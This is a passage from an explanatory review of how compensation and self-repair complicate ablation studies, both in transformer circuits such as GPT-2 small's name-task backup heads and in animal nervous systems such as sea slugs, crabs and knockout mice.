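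They also say where this reasoning fails. On some narrow sets of prompts, or with some kinds of ablation, repair may be complete or may exceed the loss. Parts near the cut-off can also end up on the wrong side of it if the amount of repair differs between them. For example, with a cut-off of 0.4 logits, the search would drop a head that adds 1.0 and gets 70% repair, because its measured effect is only 0.3, but would keep a head that adds 0.5 and gets no repair.

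McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If they are right, repair shrinks the largest effects most, which narrows the gap that Rushing and Nanda rely on.

Results from the name task suggest that the gap can disappear. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. They scored the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the target group ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranking scored 0.43 for the main heads and 0.33 for the backups, so single ablations did not help find even the main heads. Two methods that estimate effects from gradients, the slopes that training also uses, scored 0.75 and 0.81 on the main heads. The name task is known for strong self-repair, so single ablations may rank heads better on other tasks.

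Rushing and Nanda's argument is also about parts whose measured effect shrinks. A backup already has a small effect in the intact model, and a cut-off low enough to include it would also include many irrelevant heads.

### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues proposed a test for whether a circuit leaves anything out. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally and every other head writes its average output. A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). Their 26-head circuit reached 87% of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56.

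A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and feed an OR gate. C₁ alone reproduces the model's performance, so it is faithful, but it omits half of what the model uses. They therefore require the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

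|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "without the parts in K". Suppose either parallel circuit alone gives a logit difference of 3, and the proposed circuit is C₁. If K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit and its score is 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness is 3, so the test exposes the omission. If the proposed circuit contains both, the same knockout leaves 3 on each side.

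The same reasoning justifies including heads that seem to do nothing. Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if removing it matters after some other set of heads has been removed. In the parallel example, removing a part of C₁ matters once C₂ is gone. For every part of their circuit, removing it after some such set changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Removing random subsets or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, gave small scores. When they built subsets one part at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation. A large score on one subset can therefore refute a claim that a circuit is complete, but small scores on a sample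 of subsets are only weak evidence for the claim.

A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would have had no reason to add the backups.

### Removing parts and restoring them

Most automated searches for circuits start from an intact run and replace outputs with those from a corrupted prompt, which is altered so that it no longer leads to the same answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this procedure hides parallel alternatives. The paper adds a third kind of gate to AND and OR gates, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's two-part examples, corrupting an intact run misses inputs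 of OR gates, and restoring parts of a corrupted run misses inputs of AND gates. Both procedures find every input of an ADDER gate.

Some searches find only one input of an OR gate, and which one can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the inputs are A and B, and the search removes A first. The output stays intact because B still works, so the search leaves A out. It then removes B, the output is lost, and it puts B back. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Methods that estimate all effects at once from gradients find neither input. The usual preference for small circuits makes the omission worse, since one path through each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output.

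Chen and colleagues propose running both searches and comparing the results. They reason that connections found only by the corrupting search belong to AND gates, those found only by the restoring search to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needed.

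Restoration should work less well for backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, which are mostly quiet in the intact run. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate, but both inputs of their gate are on in that run. Restoring a backup head to a corrupted run inserts its small output from the intact run, worth about 0.07 logits on average, so a search might well reject it. An experimenter has to remove the name movers to see what the backup heads can do in response.

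### Ablating in groups

Ablating heads together reveals which ones compensate for each other, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues ablated every head once in 2.9 seconds, using 48 prompts and one GPU. At that speed, ablating all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes, and all the triples less than three hours.

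Testing combinations of heads takes much longer in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and testing them one at a time took 180 seconds in total. At that rate, its 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours and its 178 million triples about a year. Even triples are not enough for the name task, which involves eleven heads: three name movers and eight backups. GPT-2 small has about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of that size.

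Gong and colleagues avoid the search through all groups by starting from heads that researchers already know. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each remaining head twice. It ablates the head in the intact model and records the size of the change in the output. It then ablates the known set S, ablates the same head as well, and records the further change. The head's score is

score(u) = E(u | S) − E(u)

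where E(u) is the effect of ablating head u alone and E(u | S) is its effect once S is gone. Both measure the change across all the logits, with more weight on tokens that the intact model considers likely, so the method does not need to know the right answer. For n candidate heads, it takes 2n + 2 runs over the prompts. With the three name movers as S, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates and needs 284 runs. The whole calculation took about six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

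Subtracting E(u) matters because some heads have a large effect with or without the name movers. Ranking heads by E(u | S) alone recovered the known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.76, and the subtraction raised it to 0.94. In a separate comparison, conditional co-ablation scored 0.91 and the best gradient method scored 0.82. However, the gradient method was not given the name movers, and eight known backups are too few to establish a gap of 0.09 reliably. Conditional co-ablation scored at most 0.60 when it was also used to find the main heads, so it is a way to complete a circuit that researchers have partly found.

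The heads it finds also make the circuit behave more like the model. Gong and colleagues knocked out the name movers in the full model and in the circuit, and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for the main circuit alone, by 0.24 with the eight highest-scoring heads added, and by 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. They differed by 0.30 for the full circuit that Wang and colleagues had documented.

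A small gap does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Adding the eight heads with the largest E(u | S) reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But removing those heads together with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the heads chosen by the full score. Some of the eight probably perform general functions that many tasks need. Ablating any large group of heads can do harm for this reason, so a test on unrelated text is a useful control.

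The method also finds only the parts that respond when the chosen set S is knocked out. If these backups have backups of their own, the experimenter has to add the first backups to S and run the second scan again.

### Holding later parts fixed

An experimenter can also prevent compensation by holding later parts at their outputs from the intact run. Holding all of them fixed gives the knocked-out part's direct effect, which excludes its effects through later parts.

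Path patching is more selective than ordinary ablation because it changes a part's output only as one chosen later part receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look identical in an ordinary ablation. In the first, part A affects the output C only through part B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. B could be a source of self-repair in this second arrangement.

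Freezing normalization is a simpler step, which Rushing and Nanda recommend for keeping the network closer to its normal state. It also raised Gong and colleagues' score for identifying the backup heads from 0.94 to 0.98, because the other heads no longer appeared to gain importance when the name movers were removed.

*GIM* (2025) describes another kind of self-repair, inside a single attention head. Suppose two positions hold the same information and each gets half of the head's attention. If an experimenter blocks attention to one position, the other gets all of it, because the weights must still sum to 1, and the head's output does not change. Each position then seems unimportant, although the head needs at least one of them. Freezing later heads would not reveal this. *GIM* corrects for it in a gradient-based method by adjusting the gradients that pass through the attention step, and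 also freezes normalization.

Freezing parts of the network combines activations from two runs, which may put the network in a state that no text would produce. The experimenter also has to know which parts to freeze, and the unfrozen parts may still compensate, as the copy-suppression heads did in Gupta and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Weakening a part instead of deleting it

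Ahmad and colleagues recommend replacing deletion with graded doses. This makes experiments comparable and, at moderate doses, keeps the part within its natural range of activity.

Varying the strength of a knockout does not by itself remove the effect of compensation. Suppose a component adds 1 logit and a later component cancels 70% of whatever the first one writes. Deleting the first component lowers the output by 0.3 logits, and halving its signal lowers it by 0.15. Compensation hides 70% of the effect in both cases.

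If a backup instead switched on only after half the signal had gone, weakening the part by a quarter would cause the full loss of 0.25 logits, and the experimenter could work out the part's true contribution from small reductions. If the loss is proportional to the amount of weakening throughout, the experimenter needs another method, such as freezing the later parts, to tell whether a counterweight is offsetting the part's effect or the part contributes little.

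The approach takes more work than deletion. Ahmad and colleagues had to find the important neurons beforehand, and they needed a partner prompt with the opposite answer to define the dose. They ran eight doses, whereas an ordinary ablation study would run two.

### Which part is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the part that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that would compensate if that part were ablated. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help answer this.

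We usually test whether something is a cause by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when a substitute is ready. Suppose one guard raises an alarm, and a second guard would have raised it a moment later if the first had not. The first guard caused the alarm to sound, but it would have sounded anyway. Halpern's theory allows us to hold some facts as they actually were when we apply this test. If we hold fixed the fact that the second guard did nothing and take away the first guard, the alarm does not sound, so the first guard is the cause.

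For the name task, the equivalent is to remove the name movers while holding the backup heads at their intact outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to about 1.72. The name movers were therefore responsible for at least 0.85 of it, three times the 0.28 drop in an ordinary ablation. The backups were responsible for the 0.57 they added in the intact run. They contribute more when the name movers are missing, but that increase is part of explaining the ablated run, not the intact one.

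This answer depends on which outcome we want to explain. If the outcome is that "Mary" scores higher than "John", removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups often doesn't change it, because an average difference of 1.72 in favor of "Mary" remains. We would have to hold more of the network fixed before the name movers counted as a cause.

### Has the model lost the capability?

If a model still performs a task after an ablation, it still has the capability, whichever parts now perform the task. This matters for unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model. Disabling the part that normally performs a function is not enough if another part can replace it.

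*CLUE* (2025), an unlearning method, treats parts that each contribute a share of the output differently depending on the circuit. In the circuit for what the model should forget, it treats them as inputs to an OR gate, which stays on until all of them are off. In the circuit for what the model should keep, it treats them as inputs to an AND gate, which needs all of them on. Both choices are cautious, since any remaining part could preserve the unwanted capability and losing any part could damage a wanted one.

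Even a thorough knockout may leave some of the capability intact. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups their method had found, accuracy on the name task fell to 0.70. Removing the known backups instead left a similar accuracy of 0.72. Guessing between the two names would score 0.5.

Even if accuracy fell to the level of guessing, the result would apply only to the prompts and ablation tested. If a prompt were worded differently, the remaining parts might reach the answer by a different route. The result would also apply only to the current weights, because further training can restore a capability, as it did in the models from which Lo, Cohen and Barez had deleted concepts.

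## What can a knockout show in a nervous system where individuals differ?

Identical copies of a transformer respond identically when researchers ablate the same part on the same text. Two crabs, slugs or mice may respond differently to the same knockout, because they can produce the same output with different cell and synapse properties. Compensation already makes it hard to work out what a lost part did, and degeneracy makes it harder because how much function is lost can vary from animal to animal.

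### One cut, different outcomes

The sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* escapes threats by swimming, bending its whole body several times in a row. Three types of neuron generate the rhythm. Two of them, C2 and VSI, send their axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, through a nerve that connects the two sides of the brain. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this nerve in 11 slugs and gave 11 others the same surgery without the cut.

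The cut completely disrupted swimming in one slug, while another still made five bends, only one fewer than its uncut partner. The coefficient of variation of the number of bends (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.21 to 0.64 in the cut animals but hardly changed in the controls. According to the review *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, the cut disables swimming in about half of the animals.

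Isolated brains, which can still produce the swimming rhythm in a dish, varied in the same way. When the researchers blocked the nerve, the number of VSI bursts fell from six to two in one brain and from six to five in another.

The reason lies in where VSI's spikes start. They can start on either side of the nerve, and those from the far side travel back through the nerve to the cell body. Once the nerve is cut, VSI can drive the rhythm only with spikes from the near side, where C2 both inhibits VSI directly and excites it, mostly by activating other neurons. If the inhibition is strong, the near side produces few spikes and the rhythm ends early. The strength of this inhibition accounted for 44% of the variance in how many bursts the brains lost.

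The number of bursts before the cut had no detectable relation to how many spikes C2 triggered in VSI. Recordings of where VSI's spikes started were a better guide to the cut's effect. In 17 of 69 animals, all the spikes started on the far side, in five they all started on the near side, and in the other 47 the starting point shifted during the swim. Animals that used only the near side lost significantly fewer bursts after the cut than those that used only the far side.

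### Adding and subtracting a synapse

To test whether the inhibition causes the difference, Sakurai and colleagues changed it with the dynamic clamp, which connects a living neuron to a computer through an electrode. The computer continuously reads the cell's voltage, calculates the current that a chosen conductance would pass at that voltage, and injects that current into the cell, so the current changes with the voltage as a real one would. A negative conductance cancels some of the cell's own current. In the slug experiments, the computer imitated the inhibitory synapse and activated it whenever C2 fired.

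The table shows the average change in the number of VSI bursts, compared with the intact brain without the clamp.

| Inhibition from C2 to VSI | Nerve intact | Nerve blocked |
|---|---|---|
| natural | baseline | about 25% fewer bursts |
| increased by the clamp | no significant change | about 58% fewer |
| reduced by the clamp | about 27% more | within about 3% of baseline |

Extra inhibition did not change the number of bursts in the intact brain, but it more than doubled the loss of bursts when the researchers blocked the nerve. Reducing the inhibition almost eliminated that loss, but it also lengthened the rhythm in the intact brain. Only an increase in inhibition therefore goes undetected until the nerve is blocked.

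The clamp imitated the synapse imperfectly because its current entered at the cell body instead of at the synapse, which caused unnaturally large voltage changes, and reached only one of the two VSI neurons. The natural inhibition explained less than half of the variance between brains, so other differences must also matter.

How well a slug recovers later seems to depend on a different property. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* reports that the circuit recruits additional neurons after the cut, and that slugs recover better when it recruits more of them. A slug with strong inhibition could therefore lose most of its swimming at first and still regain more than a slug that lost less. An experimenter who tested the slugs only once, some time after the cut, could not separate the initial loss from the recovery.

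### Why the average of working neurons can fail

Researchers often average measurements from animals that differ, which can produce a neuron that behaves like none of the originals. Suppose a neuron fires normally if the product of two conductances, A and B, lies between 13 and 19. The table shows five invented neurons that meet this condition, and what happens when each loses one unit of A.

| Neuron | A | B | A × B | A × B after losing one unit of A |
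|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| average of A and of B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |

On a graph of A against B, the five neurons lie on a curve, and their average lies well off it. A neuron with the average conductances would have an A × B product of 38.4, so it would not fire normally even before the loss. If A and B instead had to add up to a fixed number, the working values would lie on a straight line, and so would their average.

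The same loss also stops neurons 1, 2 and 3, but neurons 4 and 5 go on firing normally. The product falls by 6.2 on average, from 16 to 9.8, which suggests that the loss stops the neuron, but no single neuron's product falls by 6.2.

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found this problem in a more realistic model, based on neurons from the crustacean stomach ganglion. They built 2,000 model neurons, choosing the values of five conductances at random for each, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike per burst. They treated these 164 as measurements of the same neuron in different animals, but a new model built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

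A model neuron that fires one spike per burst usually has a low sodium conductance, a low value of a certain potassium conductance, or both. A second spike needs enough sodium current to start it, and enough potassium current after the first spike to bring the voltage back down. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the one-spike neurons therefore form an L, and their average falls in the empty space between its arms. For example, one of them had a sodium conductance of 400 mS/cm² and a potassium conductance of 20 mS/cm², and another had 50 and 100. A model neuron with conductances of 229 and 60, close to their midpoint of 225 and 60, fired more than one spike per burst.

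Adjusting the average slightly did not solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more models from the region within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% fired one spike per burst. Averaging did work for the neurons that fire several spikes per burst.

Measuring each conductance separately would not have revealed the L-shaped distribution, because the values of each one formed a single group, with no sign of two kinds of neuron. Researchers who measure sodium conductance in some animals and potassium conductance in others cannot tell which values occur together. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell, although this is technically hard.

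### Channels missing for life

A mouse that lacks a gene from conception has its whole life to adjust to the loss. In *Electrical remodelling maintains firing properties in cortical pyramidal neurons*, Nerbonne, Gerber and colleagues (2008) studied mice without Kv4.2, a protein that forms channels for the A-current. This potassium current delays the next burst in pyloric neurons. In the mutant mice, pyramidal neurons, which are common excitatory cells in the cortex, had lost the A-current but fired much as normal neurons do. Their other potassium currents had grown. WashU's *Researchers find that neurons compensate for electrical changes* (2008), a report from the scientists' university, presents this growth as a sign that nerve cells can sense changes in their channels.

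A shorter-term knockout gave a different result. Yuan, Burkhalter and Nerbonne (2005), in *Functional Role of the Fast Transient Outward K+ Current IA*, put a gene for a defective Kv4.2 protein into neurons from the visual cortex of rats. This removed the A-current without changing the other potassium currents, and the neurons fired more easily. The mouse result alone would suggest that the A-current hardly affects firing, while the rat result alone would suggest that it restrains firing. The results are consistent if the mouse neurons compensated over time and the rat neurons did not, although the species and methods also differed.

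Compensation in the mice was also less complete than the first result suggested. The neurons that fired normally came from newborn animals. *A-type K+ channels encoded by Kv4.2, Kv4.3 and Kv1.4* (2012) reports that in mature neurons, losing Kv4.2 changed how much current was needed to trigger a spike and how each spike ended. It also increased repetitive firing at small injected currents but not at large ones, so testing only large currents would have missed the increase.

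### Combined knockouts

Disabling a second component can reveal compensation for the loss of the first. Tabarean (2014), in *Electrical Remodeling of Preoptic GABAergic Neurons Involves the Kv1.5 Subunit*, studied neurons in a brain region that helps control body temperature. Without the potassium channel Kv4.2, these neurons had a smaller A-current but fired as often as normal ones. They also had more of another potassium channel, Kv1.5, and the current through it was almost three times as large. Tabarean then blocked Kv1.5 with a drug.

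| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | Normal neurons | Neurons without Kv4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| before the drug | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| with Kv1.5 blocked | 15.2 | 22.9 |

Before the drug blocks Kv1.5, the lack of Kv4.2 seems to make no difference to firing. With Kv1.5 blocked in both groups, neurons without Kv4.2 fire 7.7 more spikes per second than normal ones. This is a better estimate of how much Kv4.2 slows firing, though perhaps too low, because the mutant neurons also make more of a related channel, Kv4.1. A second drug that blocks Kv1.5 produced a similar gap of 7.2 spikes per second.

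The same approach revealed a role for Kv1.4, another channel that carries A-current. Deleting its gene alone had minimal effects on mature cortical neurons. When researchers also blocked the Kv4 currents with a drug, the neurons without Kv1.4 differed from normal ones in resting voltage, firing rate and the current needed to trigger a spike.

It is hard to predict which channel to block second. *Molecular dissection of IA in cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that how the other currents change depends on which A-current gene is missing. The change also depends on the type of cell. Tabarean notes that mice without the sodium channel Nav1.6 make more Nav1.1 in Purkinje neurons but more Nav1.2 in retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain.

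### Sudden inactivation and permanent lesions

Temporary and permanent removal of whole brain regions can also give conflicting results. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in rats and songbirds. Suddenly inactivating a region impaired behaviour, but the same behaviour recovered after a permanent lesion of that region. If the region were necessary for the behaviour, the permanent lesion should have done at least as much harm.

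Otchy and colleagues infer that the sudden inactivation had off-target effects, disturbing regions other than the one they inactivated. Suppose region B can produce a behaviour by itself when its total input is between 8 and 12 units. It normally receives 4 units from region A and 6 from elsewhere. Silencing A lowers the total to 6, so B stops working, although A never carried information about the behaviour. After a permanent lesion of A, homeostatic plasticity in B could gradually make its cells two thirds more sensitive. The remaining 6 units would then have the effect of 10, and the behaviour would return.

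The same results would appear if A did control the behaviour and another region learned to do so after the lesion. In that case, the sudden inactivation would correctly show A's role in the intact brain, and the lesion would hide it. One could distinguish the two explanations by silencing A while stimulating B with a steady 4 units. If the behaviour returned at once, B had needed only the steady input. Otherwise, A was probably supplying information that steady input cannot replace.

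Neuroscientists differ in how much the discrepancy troubles them. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) quotes Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. He was not surprised, because the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture. Bence Ölveczky, one of the study's authors, was more cautious and said that sharper tools require more care.

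### Comparing each animal with itself

Testing the same animal before and after a knockout keeps differences between animals out of the comparison. This matters in crabs, where every feature of the pyloric rhythm that Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues measured varied more between animals than within one. A mouse that lacks a gene from conception can't be tested before the knockout, so researchers have to compare groups of mice.

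Comparing each animal with itself can still hide differences between animals if researchers then average the results. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who ran the 20 million pyloric simulations, point out that averaging and comparing each preparation with its own control both implicitly treat variation between animals as noise. The slug experiments show why that variation is worth keeping.

Reporting the spread also requires some care, because the coefficient of variation rises if the mean falls and the standard deviation stays the same. In the isolated slug brains, the 25% fall in the number of bursts would by itself have raised the coefficient from 0.16 to about 0.21. It rose to 0.47, so the brains did become less alike. A plot with one line per animal, from before to after, shows this without any summary statistic.

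The animals' histories can also change the result. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, describes pyloric circuits that all looked normal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature. At 31°C, circuits from 2006 and 2016 stopped completely, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean had been warmer, still produced a robust rhythm. Two laboratories that each heated crabs in only one of these years could have reached opposite conclusions.

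Repeated testing can change an animal. Marder reports that exposing a pyloric circuit to high potassium causes changes that last for many hours and show up only under another stress. An experimenter can check for drift by repeating the baseline test. Sakurai and colleagues triggered the swimming rhythm three or four times, about ten minutes apart, and blocked the nerve just before the last test, so any steady drift would have appeared in the earlier tests.

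Researchers can also use the differences between individuals as data. Onasch and Gjorgjieva propose using a circuit's responses to several disturbances to infer how its hidden conductances differ from those of other circuits. They have shown this only in models, where they could check the inferences.

### What a transformer study avoids and what it shares

A transformer researcher uses the same network with the same weights in every run, so individual differences, history and slow remodelling cannot confound the results as they can in animals. But the results describe only one model, and even closely related models can compensate through different parts, as two of the Pythia models did.

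Averaging can also mislead in transformers, for example in mean ablation. Suppose a head writes (4, 0) on half of all texts and (0, 4) on the other half. Its average output is (2, 2), which it never writes. A later neuron that responds only when both numbers are above 1 would be inactive on every real text but active under mean ablation, much as the average model neuron fired spikes that the originals did not. Resample ablation avoids this problem because it replaces the head's output with one the head has written on another text, though that output may not fit the rest of the current text.

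An ablation resembles a sudden inactivation more than a permanent lesion, because later parts receive an unusual input and have no time to adjust. They may fail because that input is unlike any they received in training, even if they did not need the information the ablation removed. Mean ablation reduces this risk when a later part mainly needs a steady input, because it keeps the head's average output and removes only what varies with the text. A steady input of 4 units would do the same for region B.

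Graded doses are the closest equivalent of the dynamic clamp in a transformer. Both let an experimenter weaken, remove or reverse a chosen signal while the rest of the system responds. In a transformer the experimenter can set the signal exactly and read every later response, whereas in the slug the current had to enter through the cell body.
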